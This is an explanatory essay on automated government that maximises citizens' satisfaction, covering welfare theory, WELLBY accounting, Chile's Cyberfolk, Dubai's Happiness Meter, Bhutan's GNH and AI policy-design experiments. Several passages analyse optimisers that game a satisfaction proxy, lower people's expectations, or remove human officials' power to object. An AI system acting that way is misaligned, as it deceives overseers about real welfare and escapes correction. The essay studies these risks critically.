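# Maximising satisfaction or minimising discontent as the goal of automated government

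## What would it mean to govern by maximising satisfaction?

Governing by maximising satisfaction means choosing laws, budgets and public services solely by how content they leave the people who live with them. The idea goes back to eighteenth-century moral philosophy. Economists in one branch of the field now work out how to apply it to public spending, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) want to build a similar goal into automated systems. Supporters regard it as the most humane standard a government could adopt. Critics doubt that anyone can measure contentment well enough to govern by it, and some would object to the goal even if that were possible.

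Suppose a city of 500,000 people tries to govern by maximising satisfaction. Every morning the city's software picks 2,000 residents at random and asks how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. It averages the answers for each district and for the whole city. It then uses past records to estimate which change would raise the city's average most, such as more buses in the east or longer clinic hours in the north. By evening it has moved money between departments, and the next morning it asks again.

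This city is imaginary, but any system of the kind has to take the same four steps:

1. Measure: find out how satisfied people are, by asking them or by inferring it from what they do.
2. Combine: turn many people's answers into one number.
3. Predict: estimate how each available policy would change that number.
4. Act: adopt the policy with the best forecast, then measure again.

An elected council that reads an annual survey before setting the budget also follows these steps, but slowly and with much debate between them.

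A system's objective is the quantity its designers build it to raise or lower, here average life satisfaction. An optimiser is any person, institution or program that searches for the action that scores best on an objective. The software is one, and so is a mayor who cares only about the average. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. The numbers in the city's database, which residents typed into their phones, are a proxy for their contentment.

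The loop comes from control engineering. In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) examine the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly's 2013 proposal that regulators should define clear outcomes, measure in real time whether they are achieving them, and adjust the rules accordingly. They compare this with a controller such as a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. The comparison is only partial, because a thermostat set to twenty degrees stops heating when the room reaches that temperature, while the city's software keeps trying to raise the average until it reaches a perfect 10.

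A recent proposal puts the whole loop into equations. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, give each person a score, Fᵢ, that covers six dimensions of life: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Life satisfaction is one ingredient of the emotional dimension. They add the scores across the population,

F = Σ ωᵢFᵢ,

where the weights ωᵢ allow some people's flourishing to count for more, for instance to correct for inequality. They model next year's total as this year's total plus a change that depends on what AI systems, institutions and the environment do. Then they put the total into the AI system's own objective:

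R = αΠ + βF.

Here Π is profit, engagement or output, and α and β set the balance. They argue that if AI makes production abundant, β should approach 1 and flourishing should dominate.

The same paper is much more cautious in its prose. Ruan and her co-authors deny that they are offering a ready-made reward function for an AI system. They would ordinarily approve a project only if, among other conditions, no dimension of flourishing fell below an agreed threshold and no affected group suffered an unacceptable loss. But the equation for R has no term for either condition, so an optimiser that maximised R as written would ignore both. The safeguards therefore have to come from outside the objective. Nobody has yet calibrated the weights or run a field trial.

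### Three theories of welfare, three meanings of satisfaction

The city asks people about their lives as a whole, but "satisfaction" has at least three meanings. It can be a feeling, such as how pleasant the last hour was. It can be a judgement, such as the answer someone gives when a survey asks about their life overall. Or it can mean that the world matches what a person wants, whether or not they know it. For example, a resident who wants the city to clean a polluted river might move abroad and never hear that it did. Her desire is satisfied in this third sense, even though neither her mood nor her view of her life has changed.

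Which meaning the city should choose depends on what welfare is, meaning what makes a person's life go well for them. *Wellbeing*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, treats improving human wellbeing as a plausible overall goal for AI systems and gives the three usual interpretations of wellbeing: the balance of pleasure over pain, the satisfaction of preferences, and objective goods such as health, relationships and knowledge.

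If pleasure is what matters, the city should sample people's moods through the day rather than ask how satisfied they are with their lives. The philosophical paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025) offers a counterexample in Stoicus, a man who has no sensory pleasure but is satisfied with his life. His life plausibly goes well, but sampling his moods would not show this.

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the city should look at votes and choices more than at moods. But people often want things because they are badly informed, and suffer when they get them. Some defenders of the theory therefore count only what a person would want if well informed. This revision is sensible as philosophy, but the city would be trying to measure wishes that nobody has actually had.

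According to objective-list theories, something can make a person's life better even if they have no interest in it. On such a view, the city should measure literacy and years of healthy life, whatever residents report. *AI Wellbeing* points out that it is hard to explain how much each good contributes under these theories, and easier under a theory based on desire. Philosophers can leave the question open, but somebody has to assign a number to a library and a clinic before a program can choose between them.

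A life-satisfaction score is evidence of welfare on all three theories, but none of them equates the score with welfare. Someone who answers 9 probably feels well, has much of what they want, and is not badly short of health or company, though the answer does not guarantee any of these.

### What the proposal assumes

The city's scheme is based on welfarism, the view that an outcome should be judged only by the welfare of the individuals in it. If the residents of two cities are equally well off, person for person, a welfarist ranks the cities equal, even if one elected its government and a general imposed the other's. Elections, rights and fair procedures can still matter a great deal to a welfarist, but only through their effect on people's welfare.

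The case for the city's software assumes not only welfarism but also that welfare is the same thing as life satisfaction, or close to it, that a simple average is the right way to combine people's welfare, and that the government is entitled to do whatever scores best. One can accept welfarism and reject any of these further assumptions. For example, someone who thinks the misery of the worst-off deserves extra weight still judges outcomes by how people fare, and rejects only the averaging.

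### From Bentham to wellbeing economics

In *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, two economists who defend the approach, credit its first large step to the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who taught that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness. The Englishman Jeremy Bentham then made the idea into a rule for legislators. His *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789, applies the principle of utility to private conduct and to "every measure of government". A measure conforms to the principle when it tends to add more to the community's happiness than it takes away. Bentham argues that the community is a "fictitious body" whose interest is the sum of its members' interests. That definition already contains the second step of the loop, and it leaves no interest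 of the crown or the nation beyond those of the people in it.

He had no instrument for measuring happiness. A century later the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined one, which he called a hedonimeter. But psychology turned to behaviourism, which held that science could study only what people do, and economics followed. In 1932 Lionel Robbins declared that nobody could compare one person's happiness with another's. As Layard and De Neve explain, an economist who accepted this could no longer say whether it was better for two people to have $50,000 each or for one to have $20,000 and the other $80,000. Economists instead came to count a change as an improvement if the winners could have compensated the losers, even if they never did. By that standard, any rise in national income is an improvement.

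Surveys revived interest in happiness. In 1974 Richard Easterlin used them to argue that wellbeing in the United States had not risen since the Second World War, despite enormous economic growth. Other researchers have disputed how far that finding holds elsewhere. From the early 1980s the psychologist Edward Diener showed that simple questions could usefully measure wellbeing, and large population surveys followed.

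Economists have since given the sum a practical unit, the wellbeing-year or WELLBY: one point of life satisfaction, on the scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. For any policy, the quantity to estimate is

ΔS = Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − δ)ᵗ ΔWᵢₜ,

where ΔWᵢₜ is the change in person i's wellbeing in year t, and δ is a small discount for the uncertainty of the future. Layard and De Neve take 1.5% a year, the official British rate.

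In an invented example, a new bus network costs £4 million and raises the life satisfaction of 20,000 people in the city by 0.1 points for two years. The formula gives this 2,000 WELLBYs in the first year and 1,970 in the second, or 3,970 in all. A counselling service costs £1 million and raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by one point for two years, which comes to 1,985 WELLBYs. *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) argues that a government with a fixed budget should spend where wellbeing rises most per pound. By that rule, the city should fund the counselling first, because it produces twice as many WELLBYs per pound, even though the buses produce twice as many in total.

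Adding up people's satisfaction scores makes sense only if a one-point gain is worth the same whoever receives it. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) observes that much policy work treats scores this way, although life satisfaction is not interchangeable between people as money is.

### The case for it

The best argument for the proposal starts with what government is ultimately for. We can always ask why a government builds roads, hospitals and schools, and then ask why that reason matters, but the answers have to stop somewhere. Layard and De Neve hold that they stop at how people experience their lives, and that health and wealth are good because of what they contribute to that. On this view, a policy that improves every official statistic but leaves people as miserable as before has failed.

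Maximising satisfaction makes people the judges of their own wellbeing. Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *A happy choice*, stress that a wellbeing measure should respect citizens' political agency and so rest on their own evaluations of their lives. This answers the common charge that a government concerned with happiness must be paternalistic. A ministry that pursues life satisfaction at least has to ask people how satisfied they are, whereas one that pursues a list of worthy goods decides what is good for them.

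Maximising satisfaction also counts everyone equally. A one-point rise in a street cleaner's satisfaction adds as much to the total as a one-point rise in a minister's. Layard and De Neve add that an extra dollar improves a poor person's wellbeing more than a rich person's, so a government trying to raise the total has a reason to redistribute income.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of national success for much of the period since 1945, does badly on both counts. It adds up the dollars of rich and poor as if they had equal value, and it leaves out any source of wellbeing that people do not buy. Simon Kuznets, who devised it to study the business cycle, warned that a nation's welfare could hardly be inferred from its national income. A critic of life satisfaction should therefore compare it with the measures that governments actually use, although the faults of those measures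 do not prove that life satisfaction is a good enough guide to policy.

*Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* argues that a government with several aims still needs an overarching criterion to decide how much each one matters. A finance minister who splits a budget between police and mental health care has already traded one against the other, even if nobody has written down how much weight each should get.

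Some happiness researchers go further and argue that life satisfaction captures things that no list of good conditions can. In their view, more freedom or schooling helps people only as far as it suits them, and nobody can tell the right amount from the conditions alone. If people live long and say they are content, the mix of conditions evidently suits them. Supporters also note that the populations most satisfied with life tend to live in free and competently governed countries, so the data seldom show the conflict between happiness and liberty that philosophers fear. Layard and De Neve respond similarly to the "nanny state" objection, arguing that freedom matters so much to wellbeing that a government pursuing wellbeing will always have reason to protect it.

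That evidence is encouraging, but its relevance is seriously limited because the governments compared were doing the usual mixture of things, some of them well, rather than maximising a satisfaction score. We can't use a correlation between freedom and life satisfaction among ordinary governments to predict what a program would find if it searched for the easiest way to raise average satisfaction.

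Layard and De Neve admit that the choice of formula for social welfare is a moral question that better science will not settle. They recommend starting with the plain sum of people's satisfaction, then checking how much the answer changes under other formulas. They want governments to offer help that people are free to refuse. They challenge their critics to name a better criterion.

### What automation adds

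Layard and De Neve's case does not depend on automation, since ministers with a good statistics office could apply it. Automation changes how the criterion works in practice, starting with how often satisfaction is measured. Ruan and colleagues say surveys are too slow and costly for organisations that are adopting AI quickly, and propose supplementing them with indicators that institutions can follow in real time, such as health-care records, workforce data and participation in civic life. Faster measurement therefore tends to mean more use of proxies. Ruan and colleagues warn that a rise in the use of support services may mean that people are in worse trouble or that help has become easier to get, but a program that reads the figure daily has to treat it as one or the other.

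Software can also act on individuals. Cristianini and Scantamburlo note that the idea of steering society by feedback is as old as cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things. They argue that the means to collect information about each person and deliver individual incentives on a vast scale are new. Instead of looking for ways to help the eastern district, the imaginary city could look for ways to raise one particular resident's score, such as a waived fee, an earlier appointment or a reassuring message. Some of this would be excellent public service. It would also require a file on everyone, and the program would tend to focus on the people whose scores are easiest to raise, who may not be those most in need.

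A program can also search far more options than a human government. A mayor and her advisers might compare a dozen budgets in a year, while a program can compare many thousands overnight, including combinations that no adviser would think of. Some of these will be real discoveries, but others will score well for reasons that have little to do with contentment, and a stronger search is better at finding both. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target, applies to mayors too, but they compare fewer options and so are less likely to find ones that raise the score without raising contentment. Ruan and colleagues warn that even small errors in an objective could cause large distortions once systems optimise across many domains by themselves.

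The last change affects the officials who carry out orders. An order to close a day centre normally passes through managers, clerks and social workers, any of whom can query it, delay it, tell a newspaper or refuse. Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe bureaucracy as a kind of machine whose human parts have limited autonomy, which still leaves them some room to object. They also cite a description of ride-hailing companies and similar platforms as "replacing middle management with APIs", the interfaces through which one program passes instructions to another. That example comes from business, but it is fairly safe to infer that government would lose its objectors in the same way if a system reallocated money within a day. Supporters may welcome this, since officials also obstruct good policies and do favours for friends. Either way, most of the power to refuse would pass to whoever writes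 the scoring rule because, as Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue, those who set the rules for the calculation can steer everyone in the database. They add that such a transfer of power may be hard to reverse.

### Two kinds of objection

Cristianini and Scantamburlo separate the risks of building such a system badly from the risks of governing by algorithm at all. It helps to divide the objections to maximising satisfaction in the same way. To do this, we can give the imaginary city a device that measures every resident's life satisfaction perfectly at every moment, and see which objections remain.

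The gauge removes several complaints about satisfaction surveys. It covers people who never answer them, and it corrects for differences in how people use the scale, as when one resident's 7 means what her neighbour would call a 5. It also stops heads of department from raising their figures by coaching people to give high marks. Complaints like these are instances of a general problem with optimising any proxy, which also affects schools judged by exam results.

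Other objections remain. Average satisfaction can still rise when a policy ruins a few people and slightly pleases many others. The residents may never have agreed to let software govern them, however content it makes them. Some people would refuse a perfectly contented life that was cut off from reality, like the one offered by the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined "experience machine". A city that tried to minimise discontent instead would have to answer the same objections.

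Suppose the software can raise satisfaction more cheaply by lowering residents' expectations than by improving their services. Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would show a rise, because residents would really be more content. Someone who equates welfare with pleasure may have to call this a success, while someone who believes in objective goods will say the city should have measured welfare instead of satisfaction. Whether a better measure would solve the problem therefore depends on which theory of welfare is true, and engineers cannot find that out by improving the measure.

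## How close has any government or AI system come to it?

No government runs anything like the imaginary city's software. Several have built parts of it, and researchers have run all four steps (measuring, combining, predicting and acting) in simulated economies and in games played for small sums of money. How close each attempt came depends on how many of these steps it completed.

### Dials for Chilean living rooms

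The earliest attempt, in Chile, barely began the first step. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who helped to run the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to the management of companies. Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over industry quickly and struggling to manage it. Beer arrived that November and, with a Chilean team, designed the system that Medina describes in *Project Cybersyn*. Telex machines would send production figures from nationalised factories to one mainframe computer, software would look for unusual changes, and officials would study the results in an operations room.

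Beer also wanted a public feedback system, which he called Cyberfolk. Medina's 2011 book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* describes Beer's handwritten plan for "algedonic meters", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, that people would use to show how happy they were with the government at any moment. The writer Evgeny Morozov, in a passage reproduced on P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, describes a pointer that a citizen could move from extreme unhappiness to complete bliss. The television network would carry the readings, and the government would see a national total.

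According to Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), Beer planned to put dials in a representative sample of households, not in every home, so that people could react to political speeches as they watched them. He hoped that the government would respond quickly to what people wanted instead of suppressing opposing views. He wrote little about how the signals would travel. According to *Project Cybersyn*, an online commentary on Medina's book, only a handful of prototype meters were ever made, with no prospect of more. Cyberfolk therefore shows what Beer hoped for, but gives no evidence of how a government behaves when it can watch such a dial.

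The factory system got further, and it measured discontent in a small way. Its software tracked "social unease" in each plant by the share of workers absent that day. If any indicator left its normal range, the software was supposed to alert the plant's manager first. Officials higher up would hear of the problem only if the manager failed to fix it within an agreed time, a delay Beer intended to protect the factory's independence. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, later recalled that his office sent the results straight to the development corporation without telling the managers. This is one engineer's memory of a project under great pressure, but it suggests that the people running such a system can easily skip a safeguard that exists only in the design.

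In October 1972, a strike by truck owners threatened to stop the supply of essential goods. As Medina recounts, the telex network carried about 2,000 messages a day during the strike and helped the government find fuel, trucks and open roads. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project. By then, the authoritarian governments of Brazil and South Africa had invited Beer to build similar systems for them. He had already warned that his tools could be used for oppression if a government adopted them without the rest of his reforms.

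### Dubai's three faces

Dubai has measured satisfaction on a far larger scale than Beer ever did. In 2015 Smart Dubai, an agency whose stated aim was to make the city the happiest on earth, introduced its Happiness Meter. After using a service, a customer taps a happy, neutral or unhappy face on a screen. The system records each vote with the organisation, the service, the time and in some cases the location. Customers can also rate details such as speed or the professionalism of staff. In his case study *Smart Dubai Happiness Meter*, Geray (2019), an adviser to the agency, counts more than 22.5 million votes and more than 650,000 comments by the end of 2018.

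The city's overall rating reached 90% in 2018. Geray does not explain how votes for the happy, neutral and unhappy faces are converted into a percentage, and the method affects how well the rating measures discontent. If a neutral vote counts as half a happy one, an office with 85 happy votes, 10 neutral and 5 unhappy scores 90. An office with 90 happy votes and 10 unhappy also scores 90, although it has twice as many unhappy votes.

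Published figures also differ on the number of touchpoints, the places where people can vote, such as apps and service centres. Accounting and Business (2019), a magazine that interviewed Smart Dubai's director general, Aisha bin Bishr, gives more than 1,000. Geray gives more than 4,400, but his figure includes individual counters within service centres, which may explain the difference.

The meter measures satisfaction with a public service, which is much narrower than satisfaction with life. Someone who renews a licence in five minutes may tap the happy face while worrying about the rent. People who give up on a service before reaching the screen don't vote, while visitors can vote, and a resident who uses ten services can vote ten times. The average vote therefore describes transactions and can't show how contented Dubai's three million residents are.

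The meter affects what officials do. Managers and city leaders can watch the results live on a website or an app, and can trace a bad score to a single counter. Organisations compare their positions, which Geray welcomes as healthy competition. He reports that several raised their scores by responding quickly to complaints. His account is plausible, but it comes from the agency that built the meter, and he offers no independent check of whether the services themselves improved.

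Dubai therefore automated measuring and combining the votes, but left people to act on the results. Its analysts used machine learning to find which features of a service were associated with happy votes, which is a step towards prediction. But Geray describes no program that forecasts the effect of a new policy and then adopts it. A manager who sees many unhappy votes can open another counter, but the meter is little help with questions such as how many homes the city should build.

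Bin Bishr told the magazine that the target was 95% by the end of 2021. It is unclear whether Dubai reached it. The city folded Smart Dubai into a new authority, Digital Dubai, in 2021. The national government's page on the meter, u.ae's *Happiness in Dubai Government*, was updated in June 2024. It describes the meter as a way to compare and rank customers' experiences across industries and areas, but gives no score or target. The omission could mean that the city missed the target, or that it met the target and stopped advertising it.

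In 2019 Smart Dubai was also testing facial recognition to estimate how happy people were as they finished their business at a service centre. Unlike a screen with three faces on it, which customers can ignore, a camera rates them whether or not they want to take part. It also replaces their own judgement with a program's guess based on their expression.

### Bhutan and the British Treasury

Two other governments use happiness as an aid to judgement rather than as a live score. Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, introduced Gross National Happiness in the 1970s, and the 2008 constitution requires the state to promote the conditions for it. Interviewers question a sample of people in all twenty districts about nine areas of life, including health, education, culture, use of time and quality of government. Life satisfaction is only one of the 33 indicators. Some early interviews took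 several hours.

Ura, Alkire and colleagues (2012), in *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index*, explain how the answers become one number. Each indicator has a level that counts as sufficient. A person counts as happy if they reach sufficiency in at least 66% of the indicators, after weighting. The index is then

GNH = H + (1 − H)A,

where H is the share of people who count as happy and A is the average share of sufficient conditions among everyone else. In 2010, about 41% of Bhutanese counted as happy, and the others had sufficiency in 56.6% of conditions on average, so the index was 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.566, or about 0.74.

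This formula would restrain an optimiser in a way that an average of life satisfaction would not. Once people have enough schooling or income, giving them more adds nothing to the index, so a government has a reason to help those who still lack something. The cut-offs also hide progress, because a family that rises from destitution to ordinary poverty may not cross any of them.

No program acts on the index. A commission chaired by the prime minister used a screening tool to judge how draft policies would affect the nine areas, so the predictions relied on officials' opinions. The effect of this screening on people's lives is unclear. Tshering Tobgay, who became prime minister in 2013, at first preferred to focus on more concrete goals but later promoted Gross National Happiness abroad.

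Bhutan's record also shows that an average taken over residents leaves out anyone who has been expelled. Human Rights Watch has documented the expulsion of more than 100,000 people of Nepali origin, about a sixth of the population, most of them in the early 1990s. The index did not exist then and cannot have caused the expulsions. But its survey began in 2008 and could not include the people who had gone, so their misery did not lower Bhutan's score.

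Britain has gone further with the prediction step. In 2021 the Treasury, its finance ministry, published guidance for officials on including wellbeing when they compare the costs and benefits of a proposal. It values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The low figure comes from the value the government already places on a year of good health, and the high one from research on how income affects life satisfaction.

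Suppose a council is considering a visiting service for 400 lonely older people, at a cost of £1.2 million in 2019 prices. Earlier trials suggest that it would raise their life satisfaction by 0.25 points for one year. The sum runs as follows:

- 400 people × 0.25 points × 1 year = 100 WELLBYs
- 100 WELLBYs × £13,000 = £1.3 million
- £1.3 million − £1.2 million = £100,000 net benefit

The service narrowly passes. At £10,000 per WELLBY, the benefit falls to £1 million, £200,000 less than the cost. The service would also fail at the central value if its effect were slightly smaller, at 0.2 points. If it saves money elsewhere, such as from fewer ambulance calls, the analyst can add that saving. But if part of the rise in satisfaction comes from something already counted, such as better health, the analyst must not count it twice.

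The WELLBY is the most direct official use of life satisfaction in choosing policy, but its role is limited. Analysts use it to estimate whether a proposal someone else has made is worth the money. The Treasury does not use a computer to search every possible budget for the one with the most WELLBYs, and ministers may reject a proposal with a high ratio of benefits to costs.

### AI systems with a welfare objective

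The systems that do search have so far worked in small artificial worlds. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a simulated economy in which artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The workers differ in skill, so some specialise in building while others sell them materials. Each one learns to earn coins without working too much, using a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning.

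A second program, the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each tax year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. Over many runs, the planner learns from the workers' responses which rates produce the highest score. This is harder than finding the best rates for people whose habits never change, because the workers keep adapting to the taxes while the planner adapts to the workers.

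The planner's main objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is

1 − G × N/(N − 1),

where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount. Take four workers with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. The total is 100 and the Gini coefficient is 0.25, so equality is two-thirds and the score is about 67.

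With four workers, this formula is equivalent to counting each coin of the poorest worker twice, each coin of the next poorest 4/3 times, each coin of the third 2/3 times, and the richest worker's coins not at all. If the richest worker gains 100 more coins, the score stays at 67. Many people would find that attractive and others would find it absurd, but the planner doesn't settle that question, because the researchers chose the formula.

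The planner's score does not include contentment either. Each worker dislikes labour, but the score reflects that dislike only where it makes workers earn less. Zheng and colleagues also tested an objective that adds up the workers' welfare, with more weight on the poor. But the researchers wrote the equation that defines each worker's welfare, so they did not have to find out how real people feel.

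In a 2020 version of the study, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher on equality times productivity than rates from a leading tax formula developed by the economist Emmanuel Saez. They did so even though the simulated workers had learned to lower their tax bills by alternating between years of high and low income. Human players did not behave quite like the simulated workers the planner had learned to tax, and when they replaced those workers in a simpler version of the game, the planner's taxes scored about the same as Saez's.

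In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) moved closer to what people prefer by training a system at the AI company DeepMind to design a rule that players would vote for. In their game, four people receive different numbers of coins, for example 10 for one player and 2 for each of the others. Everyone decides how much to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

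Suppose the rich player puts in 5 coins, two of the poor players put in 1 each, and the last puts in nothing. The fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three traditional ones, which would divide it like this:

| Rule | Rich player (put in 5 of 10) | Two poor players (put in 1 of 2) | Last player (put in 0 of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.8 | 2.8 each | 2.8 |
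| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 1.6 each | 0 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 3.7 | 3.7 each | 0 |

The AI needed far too many games to learn from live players, so the researchers recorded people playing, trained virtual players to imitate how they behaved and voted, and let the AI practise on those. The rule it developed resembled the last row of the table, but was harsher on players who put in less than about half of their coins, giving them very little in return. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a further round. The AI's rule won a majority of votes against each of the traditional rules.

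Winning a vote is a better sign of satisfaction with a rule than anything in the tax simulation. But poorer players outnumber the rich one three to one, so a system trained to win votes has good reason to please them at the rich player's expense. Under the last rule in the table, the rich player ends with 8.7 coins but would have had at least 10 by keeping everything. The two poor players who contributed end with 4.7 each instead of 2. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger to minorities and state that they are not proposing government by AI.

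Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) use the title of their paper, *Deep mechanism design*, as the name for this line of work, which trains neural networks to design auctions, taxes and rules for sharing resources. They regard two problems as unsolved: accurately modelling what people want, and fitting one rule to a group whose members want different things. Both were fairly mild in a game where everyone wanted coins.

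In a related experiment from 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to hand out resources from a common pool. Players could return some of what they received, with interest, or keep it all and let the pool run down. The system was trained to maximise the players' total return. It learned to adjust its generosity to the size of the pool, and to give less for a while to people who kept everything. The players earned more, and shared the gains more equally, than under the simpler rules the researchers tried. The researchers then studied the system's behaviour and wrote a similar rule that people could understand. Players preferred the explainable version, a preference that the system's training goal did not take into account.

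Other successors have replaced the simple simulated workers with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up to 100 of them incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census statistics, and had each decide how much to work. Another language model proposed tax rates, which produced higher total welfare in the simulations than Saez's approach. These simulated workers are more varied than the wood-gatherers of 2022, but their welfare is now whatever a language model produces when asked to play a nurse or a mechanic, which may differ from what real nurses and mechanics would report.

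### The step that nobody has taken

As of October 2026, no public body is known to have let a system that optimises for satisfaction set general policy. Governments have given software narrower jobs. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement, but he presented it as a way to keep corruption out of government contracts, not to make Albanians more content. Beijing grades local officials partly on how callers to its 12345 complaints hotline rate the response, but this applies to human officials rather than an automated system. Letting an optimiser write a government's tax code remains a thought experiment, which Mökander and Schroeder have explored.

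Moving from simulation to real government is harder than the success of the simulations might suggest. Zheng and colleagues could restart their simulated economy thousands of times, and a bad tax rate harmed no one. A real finance ministry can't restart its economy, and its citizens may take years to respond to a change. Their satisfaction also depends on wars, weather and the price of food. The ministry would have to either experiment on its citizens or trust a model of them, and much of the advantage found in simulation disappeared when real people played the tax game.

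## Can satisfaction be measured well enough to steer a government?

Before a finance ministry can experiment on its citizens or model them, it needs to measure how content they are. It could ask people about their lives, ask how they feel at that moment, or have them rate a service they have just used. It could also infer what they want from their choices, or use software to analyse their words and faces. These five methods measure different things, so the same resident could score high on one and low on another in the same afternoon.

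A question about life satisfaction is cheap to ask and covers everything the person thinks matters, including things no official would have listed. It is less good at capturing how people feel during an ordinary day, so researchers send prompts to people's phones at random times and ask how they feel right now. These reports require almost no memory and can show that a commute or a painful knee spoils two hours of every day. But they would miss the satisfaction of someone like Stoicus, or of an exhausted parent who is glad to have a newborn. Answering several prompts a day is also a chore, and busy or unhappy people may be the first to stop.

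Ratings of a service, like Dubai's three faces, help find badly run counters but cover little else. Software that analyses social media posts or facial expressions runs all day and covers some people who ignore surveys. But people who post are not a representative sample of a city, and someone smiling at a clerk may only be polite.

Text and faces also can't replace asking people, because a program must learn to interpret them, usually from people's own ratings or an observer's guesses. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) makes the same point about biology. Researchers who claim to see happiness in the brain or the bloodstream must first assume that people's reported happiness means something. If the reports are faulty, a program trained on them will reproduce the faults.

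### Uneven steps

Survey answers are ranked, so 2 is better than 1 and 1 is better than 0. Averaging them also requires treating the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2.

Suppose two towns use this three-point scale. Everyone in town A answers 1. In town B, 55% answer 0 and 45% answer 2. A has the higher average, 1.0 to 0.9. But if the top answer really stands for 3 units of happiness, B's average rises to 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 and B leads, though nobody has changed their answer. The towns tie when the top answer is worth about 2.22 units, which makes the step between the top two answers only 22% bigger than the step between the bottom two.

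Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, proved something stronger. Their argument also allows for differences among people who give the same answer. "Pretty happy" is a broad category, as Bond told Purdue University (2019), and the people in it may differ in ways that the survey can't detect. On a three-point scale, we can be sure that one group is happier on average than another only if three conditions hold:

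- nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer;
- nobody in the other group gives the highest answer;
- the share of the happier group giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle one.

The third condition covers the case where everyone in the happier group who gave the middle answer was barely in that category, while everyone in the other group who gave it almost chose the top. Any large population has people at both ends of the scale, so real data practically never meet these conditions.

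Economists usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and variance σ², a measure of how spread out people are. Bond and Lang then stretch the scale by replacing each level of happiness h with e^(ch), where c is a positive number. Everyone stays in the same order, but the gaps grow towards the top. A group's average becomes

exp(cμ + ½c²σ²).

The variance now raises the average, so a more varied group can overtake a group with a higher mean. The two draw level at

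c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²).

For example, if the first group has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1.0, and the second has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.2, they tie at c = 1, and any greater stretch puts the second group ahead. This distortion isn't outlandish, since it puts average happiness at around the 70th percentile, and average income in the United States is at the 74th. If the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking too. A reversal is impossible only if the variances are exactly equal.

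In the working paper with the detailed results, Bond and Lang (2018) apply this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, the dip in happiness in middle age, and the ranking of countries. They could reverse all nine, though some needed much more stretching than others.

### How uneven are they really?

Bond and Lang showed that reversals are possible, but not how likely they are. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply that changing the values of the answers can reverse a result only if the factor being studied pushes people in different directions at different points on the scale. We can check this by comparing the share of people above each cut-off on the scale. In the two towns, everyone in A is above 0, compared with 45% of B, but nobody in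 A reaches 2, compared with 45% of B. Town A ranks higher at the first cut-off and B at the second, so the overall ranking depends on the spacing of the answers. If a policy raises the share of people above every cut-off, no spacing can turn the gain into a loss.

Kaiser and Vendrik apply this to Easterlin's finding that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. Between 1973 and 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both tended to fall as income rose. If the steps between answers are equal, average happiness fell slightly. It rose only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", and no spacing makes the rise statistically significant. Bond and Lang found a significant rise, but mainly because their method also lets happiness vary with income among people who give the same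 answer. The survey provides no direct evidence about that variation, so this reversal is hard to treat as more than a possibility.

Kaiser and Oswald looked at people's behaviour for evidence that the steps on a satisfaction scale are even. They used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for at least 20 years, and checked whether satisfaction with a home, job, partner or health in one year predicted moving house, leaving the job, separating or going into hospital in the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts such as income, education and marital status, though often by a small margin. The chance of leaving fell by roughly similar amounts with each extra point of satisfaction.

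That is good evidence that the scores are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that each step on the scale marks an equal change in happiness, because that inference assumes that the chance of leaving falls evenly as people become happier. If people put up with mild unhappiness and leave only when it becomes severe, the scale could be uneven even though departures fall in a straight line as scores rise. Kaiser and Oswald also caution that the pattern may not hold in poorer countries.

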